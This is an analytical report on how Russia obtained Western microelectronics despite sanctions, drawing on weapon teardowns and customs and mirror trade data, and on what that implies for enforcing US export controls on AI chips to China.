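# Russia's Evasion of Microelectronics Sanctions and What It Shows About Enforcing AI Chip Controls

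## What are the two sets of controls, and how do they work?

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods or technology to certain places, buyers or uses without a government licence. Since 2022 governments have introduced two large sets of export controls on computer chips. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU members, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and others (the coalition countries) moved to cut off Russia's supply of microelectronics to weaken its arms industry. Eight months later the United States restricted the sale to China of AI chips, the high-performance processors that companies use to train and run AI models. The best known are Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200. Both sets of controls cover dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, and traders in third countries have helped buyers get around both.

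### Licences, lists and the reach of American law

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most of these rules. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it.

The Commerce Control List restricts exports based on what the item is. Each entry has a classification number and usually a technical threshold, so an entry may cover a fast processor but not a slower one. Most ordinary chips, such as the microcontroller in a washing machine, meet no threshold, so before 2022 American firms could ship them to Russia without a license.

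The Entity List restricts sales to particular buyers. It names foreign firms, institutes and people whose activities the US government considers a threat to its security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to sell them goods that other customers can buy without one. Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 over sales to a Chinese military university that had been on the list since 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The list's weakness is that it identifies firms by name, and a business can change its name or owner. In November 2020 Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company on the list, sold its Honor business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed buying American technology.

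An exporter can still ship goods that require a licence if the government approves the application. BIS and other departments review each application from a starting point set in the rules. Under a "presumption of denial", the application will almost certainly fail, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open. Several of the biggest changes for China in 2025 and 2026 altered this starting point but kept the licence requirement.

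US controls would miss most of the trade in advanced chips if they covered only goods exported from the United States. Nvidia designs its processors in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to such foreign-made goods if they meet two tests. An item meets the first if its maker used certain American technology or software, or if the factory runs on equipment that is itself a product of American technology. It meets the second if it is going to a country or firm that the rule names. The seller of an item that meets both tests needs a US licence, even if the seller, the factory and the buyer are all foreign. Nearly every advanced chip in the world meets the first test, because advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American tools.

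The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei in 2020, then wrote versions for Russia and for advanced computing in 2022. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the rule to foreign-made equipment for manufacturing chips.

Enforcement is more modest than the law's reach suggests. BIS has its own agents and can carry out end-use checks, which are visits or inquiries to confirm that an exported item is where the buyer declared and is being used as declared. Customs officers can hold shipments, and the Justice Department prosecutes criminal cases. The Treasury can also impose secondary sanctions, which penalise firms or banks in third countries for dealing with a sanctioned party. The EU adopts its sanctions jointly, but each member state is responsible for policing its own exporters.

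Sellers do much of the daily work, since they must screen customers and watch for warning signs. Their liability depends on what they knew or had reason to know, and the Congressional Research Service observes that this standard limits a firm's responsibility for where its products end up. It adds that BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed buyers in China.

Smugglers evade the controls through diversion, which means sending a controlled item to a buyer or country other than the one on the paperwork. They usually do this by transshipment, moving the goods to their real destination through a third country. Transshipment requires an intermediary between the maker and the end user, such as a distributor, trader, forwarder or shell company, so a manufacturer can check its customer honestly and still lose track of a chip two sales later.

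### The controls on Russia

On 24 February 2022 BIS began to require licences for exports to Russia of electronics, computers, sensors, navigation equipment and other listed technology, much of which had not needed a licence before. It told its officers to refuse most applications, and soon extended the controls to Belarus. One foreign direct product rule covered Russia as a whole, and a stricter one covered military end users. Partner governments adopted similar controls, and in return the United States exempted their exporters from parts of the American rules.

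The first measures were based on the Commerce Control List, so they left out many of the cheap, ordinary chips that are also used in missiles. To cover those chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began using customs codes. Nearly every country classifies traded goods under the Harmonized System, in which the first six digits of a code mean the same thing everywhere. A rule that lists a code covers every product under it, however unsophisticated. BIS quickly expanded this practice. In June 2024 it added 522 six-digit codes in a single rule, which it said was intended to undermine the Russian and Belarusian industrial bases.

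BIS worked with the EU, Japan and the UK on the Common High Priority (CHP) list, because exporters and customs officers needed to know which of the many controlled codes mattered most. The list had 45 codes in late 2023 and has had 50 since February 2024, when BIS published its *Common High Priority Items List* (2024). The EU's text, which Respectus' *List of Common High Priority Items* reproduces, ties the selection to parts that investigators recovered from the battlefield, and names the Kalibr cruise missile as one of the weapons concerned.

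The list has four numbered tiers. The lower two each have an A and a B part, which makes six in all.

| Tier | Codes | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Integrated circuits, which Russia can hardly make for itself and which few firms supply | 8542.31, processors and controllers |
| 2 | 5 | Electronics that Russia can partly make but prefers to buy from coalition countries | 8532.24, multilayer ceramic capacitors |
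| 3.A | 16 | Further electronic components, with a wider range of suppliers | 8541.29, power transistors |
| 3.B | 9 | Mechanical and other components | 8482.10, ball bearings |
| 4.A | 11 | Equipment for making and testing electronics | 9030.20, oscilloscopes |
| 4.B | 5 | Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts | 8457.10, machining centres |

The list itself imposes no restrictions. According to the law firm BakerHostetler's *Current State of U.S. Export Controls* (2023), the items on it already needed a licence for Russia, and the coalition published it to clamp down on diversion. Banks can use it to decide which payments to check, and Turkish or Kazakh customs offices can use it to decide which shipments to inspect. BIS has also targeted traders directly. In February 2024, it put 30 parties outside Russia on the Entity List, with 16 addresses in Turkey, eight in China and the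 rest in the United Arab Emirates, Kyrgyzstan, India and South Korea, according to BakerHostetler's *Current State of U.S. Export Controls* (2024).

Customs codes group very different chips together. Code 8542.31, for example, covers both fifty-cent microcontrollers and expensive processors, so trade data can show the dollar value of processors that crossed a border but seldom which ones they were. Most estimates of Russia's imports rely on this kind of data.

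### The rules on AI chips for China

The controls on AI chips started from the opposite end, with a technical definition of a few very powerful products. On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted chips that passed two thresholds at once, one for computing performance and one for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its neighbours. The performance measure, now called total processing performance (TPP), is simple to calculate:

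TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers in each operation

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. The chip's connections ran at 600 gigabytes per second, which met the other threshold exactly. Nvidia responded with two versions for China, the A800 and H800. They computed as fast as the originals, but their connections ran at 400 gigabytes per second, which made them legal to sell. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model on the H800.

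A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that opening by dropping the test of connection speed, so that a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under control. It also limited performance density (TPP divided by chip area) to stop buyers from reaching the same total with a larger number of small, dense chips. From November 2023, exporters needed a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. Nvidia responded with another redesign, the H20. Its TPP was only about 2,370, but it had plenty of fast memory, which suits it to running trained models.

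In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips depend on, and put 140 more Chinese entities on its list. On 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the most ambitious attempt so far to deal with third countries. The rule sorted the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could buy freely. Most other countries faced a cap on the total computing power they could import, with an easier path for data centres that BIS had approved in advance. The third tier, which included China, Russia and North Korea, faced a presumption of denial. Industry and several allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed on the books for another eighteen months, and exporters were unsure which parts still applied.

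In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, which stopped sales. In August BIS approved the H20 and a comparable AMD chip on condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed to a legal problem with this condition, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a statute bars BIS from charging fees for licences. The Chinese government also raised security concerns about the H20.

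Then the administration moved to a much stronger product. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in return for a payment to the government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20. The legal form followed on 15 January 2026 in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions are detailed:

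- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers for use in the United States.
- The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, in the United States, before the chips go on to China.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must name remote users with ties to China, Russia and six other countries or territories.

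The rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities outside China. On paper, then, a Chinese firm had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

US approval of chip exports to China led to little trade. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that very few H200s had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China also required import licences, and the first deliveries under them came only in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Records that a House committee released in November show that BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that applicants had sought. It was unclear how many had reached China (Inquisitr, 2026,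 *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*). The same week, Nvidia was reported to have stopped selling AI chips to China (Bloomberg, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*).

The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals with chips that never enter China. Under the earlier rules, a Chinese company could often legally rent computing power over the internet from a data centre in another country, such as Singapore. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre, or a group of linked ones, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. By the TPP formula, that threshold is roughly 760 H100-equivalents (H100e),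 a unit analysts often use that equals the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. A cluster of that size is small by the standards of companies that train leading models.

Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for five more countries where BIS sees a risk of diversion, and it formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule. As of December 2026, the legal channel for H200-class chips to China is open, but Nvidia is not using it. More powerful chips still face a presumption of denial, and remote access is controlled for the first time on this scale.

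### Two different aims

BIS says the measures against Russia restrict what the country needs to sustain its attack on Ukraine, and the CHP list starts from components found in Russian weapons. If the measures succeeded, Russia's missiles and drones would be fewer, worse or more expensive.

The aim of the controls on China is less clear, and it has shifted. The Congressional Research Service describes an effort to keep the American lead in advanced chips and AI while slowing China's development of rival capabilities, both civilian and military. Morrison Foerster's lawyers see a long-term trend towards limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI models. The January 2026 rule has a more modest aim, with conditions meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. By licensing hundreds of thousands of chips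 and taking a share of the revenue, the US government is managing China's total computing capacity rather than trying to cut off its supply of chips.

The difference affects how much a leak matters. A few suitcases of processors can keep a missile production line running, whereas a company training a leading AI model needs tens of thousands of chips and the buildings and electricity to run them. Yet evasion starts the same way in both cases, with a buyer in a third country whose paperwork is in order. Russia kept importing listed goods in large quantities after 2022, and its evasion is far better documented than evasion of the AI chip controls. The comparison has to establish whether the routes that supplied Russian arms factories can also carry enough AI chips to defeat a limit on total computing capacity, and which of the measures that slowed the Russian trade would also slow the trade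 in AI chips.

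## What did weapons taken apart in Ukraine reveal?

Much of the evidence that Russia depends on Western chips comes from the wreckage of its weapons. Since 2022, Ukrainian officials and foreign researchers have taken apart hundreds of missiles and drones, listed the electronics inside and tried to work out how Russia got them. The lists prove that Russian weapons rely on chips from American, European and Asian brands, but they are weaker evidence of when Russia bought the chips and from whom.

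### From the wreck to the distributor

Specialists can only examine the parts of a weapon that survive the crash. In January 2026 Ukrainian forces shot down two Geran-5 drones, a new jet-powered model. One was badly damaged, but the other was intact enough for specialists to identify some of its parts, according to The Kyiv Independent's *American, European microchips found in Russia's latest missile-like drone* (2026). In a teardown, specialists open each electronic unit, remove the circuit boards and photograph the markings on every component they can reach.

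A chip usually carries a logo and a part number, and often a code for its date of manufacture. In one common format, 2302 means the second week of 2023. The logo and part number identify the brand and model, but the country of manufacture is harder to determine because many chip companies, like Nvidia, use factories abroad. In these studies, an "American" chip is therefore one with the mark of a company headquartered in the United States, though the chip may never have been there.

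The investigators then ask the maker who bought the part, and ask that buyer who bought it next. Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, has done this on the largest scale. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025) reports that by April 2025 CAR had documented well over 12,000 components from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons in Ukraine and had sent manufacturers more than 1,500 trace requests.

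In one of these traces, CAR investigated two components from a European company that were found in North Korean ballistic missiles fired at Ukraine. The company made one in November 2017 and the other in March 2021, and legally exported each to a distributor in Hong Kong about a month later. The distributor's reported customers were three wholesalers in China, one of which had attended trade shows for business between China and North Korea since at least 2009. CAR could not follow the parts past the wholesalers, so even this successful trace did not show how they reached the missile factory.

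Many components cannot be traced to a single sale. Manufacturers make cheap ones by the million without individual serial numbers, so they may be able to match a part only to a production batch. The sample is also uneven, because Conflict Armament Research (CAR) examines only some of the wreckage, in varying condition.

### What the counts show

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, published the first large study, *Silicon Lifeline*, in August 2022. Byrne, Somerville and colleagues examined 27 of Russia's most modern military systems, including cruise missiles, communications equipment and electronic warfare systems. They found at least 450 types of foreign component, about two-thirds of them from firms based in the United States and others from Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and five European countries. They concluded that the right policies could make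 the wartime damage to Russia's military capability permanent.

In December 2023, Ukraine's anti-corruption agency published its records online in what it called the first open database of foreign components in weapons (NACP, 2023). A month later, the database listed 2,797 components, according to *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024). Of these, 2,007 (72%) came from American producers and 112 (4%) from Chinese producers. Coalition countries, including the United States, accounted for 95% in total. The Ukrainian experts who dismantled the weapons saw no clear sign that Russian or Chinese parts were replacing advanced Western ones. Bilousova and colleagues were optimistic about this finding because a country that cannot find substitutes remains vulnerable to export controls.

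By 13 November 2026, the database had grown to 6,377 components from 214 weapon units, according to War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons*. The total rises as Ukrainian specialists examine more weapons, so it cannot show whether Russia is using more or fewer foreign chips than before.

The American share depends heavily on which parts investigators count. RUSI and the Ukrainian database counted only foreign parts, while CAR also counts Russian ones, and it found American marks on one-third of all the components it documented in Russian missiles and drones. In a CAR sample of 3,211 components, Russian companies had made about 36% of the parts in missiles but 7% of those in drones. A figure such as 72% is therefore a share of the foreign parts on a list, not of all the parts in a missile.

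### Inside a missile and a drone

Byrne and colleagues found 31 foreign components in the Kh-101, a cruise missile that Russian bombers launch at targets across Ukraine. Later counts are much higher. The President of Ukraine's *More Must Be Done to Ensure That New Advanced Components Are Not* (2026) cites Ukrainian experts' figure of more than 100, and War & Sanctions' *Kh-101 Missile* lists 138 parts, though some of those are Russian. The count probably rose because investigators examined more wrecks, and more thoroughly.

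Much of the missile's electronics keeps it on course. A flight computer steers it, a satellite receiver fixes its position, and a Doppler radar measures its speed and drift. An optical system compares the ground below with stored images, which helps when Ukrainian jamming blocks the satellite signal. Russian firms assemble all these units but rely on foreign chips. The makers on the Ukrainian list include Intel, Texas Instruments and Xilinx, an AMD company known for chips that engineers can reconfigure for tasks such as fast signal processing. The list also includes simpler parts such as power converters, which supply each circuit with the right voltage.

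The Geran-5 is a cheaper weapon. Ukrainian intelligence considers it a copy of Iran's Karrar drone. It weighs up to 850 kilograms at take-off and cruises at 450 to 600 kilometres an hour, according to ArmyInform's *Intelligence reveals characteristics and component base of Russia’s new Geran-5 UAV* (2026). Its jet engine is Chinese. Its satellite receiver contains chips from three American brands, Texas Instruments, CTS and Monolithic Power Systems, and another unit holds a chip from Germany's Infineon. The CTS parts are clock oscillators, which provide the very steady timing the receiver needs to work out its position from the arrival times of radio signals.

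In early autumn 2026 Russia began using a shorter and faster version, the Geran-5 K5-K. One landed almost undamaged in a Ukrainian field, and specialists found 93 foreign electronic components in it, as UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile* reported. Most of them were American, according to Ukrinform's *У ГУР дослідили нову «Герань-5 К5-К»* (2026). This version also uses a camera to match the ground below with stored images, much as the Kh-101 does.

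### Were the parts under control when the makers sold them?

When Conflict Armament Research (CAR) asked manufacturers and governments about parts from weapons wreckage in Ukraine, many replied that no export control applied at the time of sale. That is plausible for parts sold before the 2022 rules. Some of the American parts belong to EAR99, a residual category that covers low-technology goods.

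An exporter can still sell an EAR99 chip to an ordinary distributor in Hong Kong without a licence, unless the chip is going to an embargoed country, a buyer of concern or a prohibited use. So in many cases the maker's sale is lawful, and the violation comes later, when a trader sends the chip on to Russia.

The controls on shipments to Russia itself now cover almost all the components found in recovered weapons. CAR compared the components of a Russian Kh-69 cruise missile, a North Korean ballistic missile and a group of Shahed-type drones with the Common High Priority list, and found that less than 10% fell outside it. About 40% of the parts in the Kh-69 belonged to Tier 1, the most critical group, as did more than a quarter of those in the drones. Governments have largely identified the right goods, so adding more customs codes would do little to keep parts out of weapons like these.

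### What date codes add

A brand name on a chip is not enough to prove that sanctions failed, because Russia may have bought the chip years before the invasion. *Dating newly produced Russian missiles used in Kyiv attacks* (2022), by Conflict Armament Research (CAR), used production codes to date two Kh-101 missiles that hit Kyiv on 23 November 2022. Russia had built one between July and September of that year and the other in October or November, well after the controls began. But most of the components that CAR could date in Russian weapons at that time were made from 2014 to 2021, so Russia may have been building new missiles from a stock of chips it had acquired legally.

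A chip's date shows only the earliest point at which Russia could have installed it. FDD's *Data From Downed Kh-101 ALCMs* notes that one Kh-101 contained a chip marked March 2019, which proves only that Russia finished the missile after that month.

Dates after February 2022 are much stronger evidence, because chips made after the invasion can't have come from a pre-war stockpile. Investigators could date only two chips in the first Geran-5, both CTS oscillators, one made in February 2024 and the other in September 2025. The second went from a factory to a Russian drone plant, and then to Ukraine, in less than five months.

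CAR found an even faster case in an Iranian-made Shahed drone. Ukrainians recovered the wreck on 22 April, and it contained a power converter made in the second week of January 2023. A company based in China made the converter, so the case shows how quickly drone factories can obtain parts but is not evidence of a leak from a coalition country. Investigators need both a part's brand and its production date to distinguish fast supply from such a leak.

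In a Kh-69 missile that Russia fired near Kyiv in August 2024, however, the newer components were mostly Russian. CAR could date 466 of the missile's components. Russian companies had made 29% of those from 2021, 90% of those from 2023 and 94% of those from 2024. Russia may have been replacing foreign chips with its own. But foreign chips can pass through several traders or sit in a warehouse for years, while Russian ones can go straight from factory to factory, so the newest parts would be mostly Russian even if the missile's designers had replaced very little. One missile is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and the drones show no such trend. CAR identified the brands of more than 1,400 components in 20 Shahed-type drones recovered between 2022 and 2024, and all but 15 were foreign.

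### Fakes and salvage

CAR has confirmed with manufacturers that some of the chips bearing well-known brand names are counterfeit. The problem is worst in North Korean missiles, where CAR found that more than half of the identified components were fakes, according to Militarnyi's *CAR* (2026). Vladyslav Vlasiuk, the Ukrainian president's commissioner for sanctions, told the Kyiv Independent that around 30% of the Western-branded chips in Russian weapons could be counterfeits or unauthorised extra output from Asian factories, which would leave about 70% as genuine products. The estimate is rough, but Vlasiuk has reason to stress Western involvement, so he is unlikely to have overstated the share that isn't genuine.

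Fakes weaken the date evidence too, because a counterfeiter can print any date on a chip. Only the maker can confirm that it made a particular part in a particular week, which is one reason CAR's formal traces are stronger evidence than a photograph of a circuit board.

The idea that Russia salvages its chips from household goods has less support. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, told a Senate hearing in May 2022 that Russian forces were stripping dishwashers and refrigerators for parts, and politicians and journalists widely repeated the claim. Hayes points out that no direct evidence for it has emerged. Russian engineers do use the kinds of commercial chips found in appliances, but they can buy them new from traders.

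### Are Chinese parts taking over?

By 2026 Ukrainian officials were describing a change that Bilousova and colleagues had not seen two years earlier. In May, Vlasiuk spoke of "a forced shift from some Western components to Chinese alternatives" and credited sanctions for it. There had been earlier signs. When Ukrainian military intelligence published almost 200 newly identified parts in April 2025, the number of American components had fallen, according to dev.ua's *For the first time, a part from India was found in Russian*. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new attack drone full of American, European, Chinese components* reported that specialists found 45 foreign parts in another jet drone, the Geran-3, of which about half were American and eight Chinese. The Chinese share, about 18%, is well above the 4% in the January 2024 database, but the comparison is weak because the database covers many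 kinds of weapon and this is one drone.

China's role is easiest to see in larger parts. The Geran-3 and Geran-5 have Chinese jet engines. On one propeller-driven version of the Shahed, a Russian factory replaced the Iranian engine with a Chinese copy of a German design, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. Chinese chipmakers such as GigaDevice and HiSilicon also appear in the Ukrainian database.

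Yet the weapons that Ukraine took apart in the autumn of 2026 still contained many American chips. US companies made more than three-quarters of the components in the Geran-4's onboard computer, according to Militarnyi's *Geran-4’s On-Board Computer* (2026). Militarnyi's *28 out of 37 Parts Made in USA* (2026) reported that they also made 28 of the 37 foreign parts that Ukrainian intelligence listed for the Kometa, a Russian antenna system that protects satellite navigation from jamming. Chinese parts have become more common, especially in drones, but they have not displaced American brands in the electronics that guide them. The database total is not broken down by year of manufacture, so it cannot support a firm estimate of this shift.

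More capable computers have also begun to appear in the wrecks. In August 2026 Ukrainian officials showed diplomats an Nvidia Jetson Orin recovered from an S-71M cruise missile, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine claims it found over 5,000 foreign-made components in over 200 Russian* (2026). The Jetson is a small computer for robots and cameras. It is far weaker than the data-centre chips that the United States restricts from export to China, but it can run image-recognition software on board a weapon.

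### The makers' reply

Chipmakers say they did not sell these parts to Russia. Texas Instruments told the Kyiv Independent in 2025 that it had stopped sales to Russia and Belarus in February 2022, that any later shipment was "illicit and unauthorized", and that it required its distributors to follow the same policy. Infineon closed its Russian business in 2022 and ended all deliveries, including those the law still allowed. It has also said that controlling a product's sales over its whole lifetime is hard.

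CAR found no sign that any of the manufacturers had exported missile or drone components directly to Russia since the invasion, or had known before a sale that their products would end up in weapons. A European maker of a relay that CAR found in a North Korean missile said it sold the part for many civilian uses through several distributors, put no serial numbers on it, and had no control over resale, including online.

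The reply leaves open how much the makers could have found out. Vlasiuk wants them to run internal investigations with Ukrainian help and identify the resellers who divert their chips. Whether the makers' checks are adequate is also at issue in lawsuits against chipmakers. CAR traced hundreds of supply chains for parts from different manufacturers, and many led to the same few large distributors, which suggests that such investigations would be worthwhile. A maker that sees only its own sales might not notice this pattern, but the distributors have records of who bought the chips next.

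## How much did Russia still import, and what did it pay?

Teardowns show that foreign chips reached Russian arms factories, but not how many arrived or at what price. Researchers estimate this from trade data, and their results differ widely. In January 2024, Bilousova and colleagues at the KSE Institute, a research centre of the Kyiv School of Economics, reported that Russia's imports of priority goods (those on the Common High Priority list) were only 10% below their pre-sanctions level. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, July 2026), from the same institute, put the fall at more than half. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that imports of all sanctioned goods fell by 27% through 2023. The studies used different data, covered different periods and counted different goods. For chips, imports fell according to some data and rose according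 to others.

### Two kinds of data

Russia has refused to publish trade figures by product since 2022, so researchers rely on two substitutes.

One source is a leaked copy of the declarations that importers file with Russian customs. Each record covers one shipment and lists a ten-digit product code, the value and weight, the sender, the Russian buyer, and the countries where the goods were shipped from and made. Researchers can often identify the brand from the written description. Using such records, Bilousova and colleagues found that at least 43.9% of the priority goods Russia imported from January to October 2023 carried the brands of companies headquartered in coalition countries, although only 4.8% were shipped from those countries. Export statistics can't show this because they record the destination of goods but not their brand.

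The leaked records miss much of the trade within the Eurasian Economic Union, the customs union that Russia forms with Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. They also became less complete after 2023. Up to then, their totals look sound. Egorov and colleagues added up all the shipments and got almost exactly the figures that Russia's statistics agency published before the war, and close to the figures from its trading partners after it began. This check would not catch errors in a single product such as processors.

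The other substitute is mirror statistics, which estimate Russia's imports from what its trading partners report exporting to it. Most countries send these figures to Comtrade, a United Nations database, using six-digit customs codes. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, uses data from 38 countries to follow Russia's overall trade this way in its *Russian foreign trade tracker* (2022). The KSE Institute's coverage is wider. According to the first edition of its *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), the countries with usable data supply 97% to 98% of Russia's imports.

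The missing countries matter more for priority goods than for trade in general, so that figure is less reassuring than it looks. The United Arab Emirates publishes no trade data by product, and the institute had earlier traced to it about 5% of Russia's priority goods in 2023. When the first edition came out in April 2026, Kazakhstan's figures stopped at February 2024 and Thailand's at February 2025. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) notes that Belarus stopped declaring its exports to Russia in 2023 while still reporting its trade with everyone else.

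Mirror statistics also depend on exporters declaring the true destination. If a trader in Hong Kong declares that a shipment of chips is going to Kyrgyzstan, it isn't counted as an export to Russia. The Russian buyer has less reason to lie to Russian customs, since importing the chips is legal in Russia. Risinger and colleagues compared mirror statistics with Russian customs data and found that exporters under-reported priority goods by far more than shipping and insurance costs could explain. China and Hong Kong were two important sources of the difference. They conclude that their own tracker systematically undercounts evasion.

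### Why the estimates differ

Measuring the same goods both ways is the best test of how much the data matter. Kossek and Stewart (2024), in *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?*, did this for the integrated circuits in Tier 1 of the priority list.

| Study | Data | Goods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilousova and colleagues | Customs records | 45 priority codes | 10% lower than before the sanctions |
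| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Mirror statistics | 50 priority codes | Lower by more than half for an extended period |
| Egorov and colleagues | Customs records | All sanctioned products | 27% lower, relative to unsanctioned products |
| Kossek and Stewart | Mirror statistics | Tier 1 chips | Lower by half to two-thirds in 2022 and 2023 |
| Kossek and Stewart | Customs records | Tier 1 chips | Clearly higher in 2023 than in 2020 and 2021 |

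The 10% figure may understate the drop for January to October 2023. Bilousova and colleagues put average imports at $1.04 billion a month from January 2021 to February 2022, $565 million in the first five months of the war, and $932 million from January to October 2023. But their total for those last ten months is $8.77 billion, or $877 million a month, which is about 15% below the January 2021 to February 2022 average. The $932 million matches the average for the whole recovery, from August 2022 to October 2023.

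The average before the sanctions is also unusually high because it includes the last quarter of 2021, when Russia imported $1.59 billion of priority goods a month. Bilousova and colleagues interpret this as preparation for war. Without those three months, the earlier average in the customs records drops to about $890 million a month, almost the same as in 2023.

Russia's spending on less critical goods did not recover as much. Bilousova and colleagues also tracked goods under 485 ten-digit customs codes that they considered important to the arms industry, including car parts and transmission shafts. Imports of these goods stayed about 29% below their earlier level.

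Egorov and colleagues estimated how much the sanctions themselves had reduced trade. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in sanctioned trade with the change in similar unsanctioned trade. Comparing 2021 with 2023 alone wouldn't isolate the effect of sanctions, because the war also disrupted shipping, moved the exchange rate and changed what Russians wanted to buy.

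Suppose Russia's imports of a sanctioned pump fall from $100 million to $60 million, while its imports of a similar, unsanctioned pump fall from $100 million to $80 million. The second fall suggests that imports of the sanctioned pump would also have fallen by 20%, to $80 million, without sanctions. The actual $60 million is 25% less than that, so the sanctions reduced trade in the pump by 25%, not 40%.

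They first applied the method to combinations of product and country, such as ball bearings from Germany. They compared each banned combination with the same product from countries that still allowed its export, and with other products that the same country still allowed. Direct imports of the banned combinations fell by 55% on average and by 72% by the end of 2023. Russia then bought more of the same products from China, Turkey and other friendly countries. To measure how much of the loss these purchases replaced, the economists repeated the comparison using Russia's imports of each product from the whole world, and got the fall of 27%.

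The design assumes that trade in sanctioned and unsanctioned products would have moved together without the sanctions. The two did move together from 2019 to 2021, which supports the assumption. But the estimate would still overstate the sanctions' effect if Russian buyers switched from banned products to permitted ones, since that raises trade in the permitted products, and understate it if the war increased Russian demand for banned products. A second version of the analysis, based on when the first government banned each product, found a smaller fall of about 18%.

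The 27% is also an average over some 10,000 product codes that counts an obscure chemical as much as processors, so it does not measure the change in Russia's total spending on sanctioned goods. It is consistent with a recovery in priority goods, which Egorov and colleagues also found. When they looked only at product codes that Ukrainian intelligence links to weapons, imports had not fallen significantly relative to other goods, and may have risen.

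Emlinger and Lefebvre, economists at the French research institute CEPII, reached a similar result by another method. For each product, they checked whether extra deliveries from countries that had not imposed sanctions made up for the volume lost from countries that had. By 2023, they did for 37% of sanctioned products but 73% of those on the priority list. These are also shares of product codes, so they could barely reflect a large loss in a few valuable products.

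Russia's civilian economy seems to have borne much of the shortage. *Trade Sanctions* also uses the accounts of more than two million Russian firms, and finds that revenue at firms that had relied on goods later banned fell by about 13% compared with other firms. Because these accounts come from the tax authority and not from customs, the drop makes it unlikely that the missing imports were arriving unrecorded. Firms with military contracts suffered about as much as the rest, so the protection seems to have covered particular parts more than the arms industry as a whole.

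For sanctioned goods in general, the two kinds of data agree. Egorov and colleagues repeated their analysis with mirror statistics and found a fall in imports at least as large. *High-priority battlefield items and television sets*, a Bank of Finland study, used mirror statistics for machinery and electronics and also concluded that Russia had replaced some but not all of the lost goods. The two kinds of data disagree about priority goods, whose exporters have the strongest reason to hide the destination.

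The other differences between the two KSE estimates explain less. The five codes added to the list are too few to account for the difference between a fall of 10% and one of more than half. The later study runs through 2025, and imports may really have dropped after 2023, when the United States began to threaten foreign banks with secondary sanctions. But Kossek and Stewart found a wide gap between the two kinds of data within 2023, so the later period can't fully explain the difference.

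### China's share

Direct exports of priority goods from coalition countries to Russia have almost disappeared. China supplied 25% to 30% of these goods before the war and now supplies about 75%, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock. No other country has come close to that share, apart from a brief surge from India in 2024.

The 75% is a share of reported exports and counts Hong Kong separately. In the customs records for 2023, 53% of priority goods came from mainland China and 23% from Hong Kong. If Hong Kong's traders hide more of their sales than mainland exporters do, the mirror statistics overstate the mainland's share. Some goods from China are not Chinese brands, since Western companies also manufacture there and distributors resell imported parts.

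China has replaced lost supplies of some goods much better than others. By 2025 it supplied 95% of Russia's reported imports of static converters, which change electric current from one form to another. It had made up nearly all the volume that Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark once sold. China's share of imports of parts for radar, transmission and display equipment doubled to 81%, but only because other suppliers left, and the value of its sales of these parts fell by more than half.

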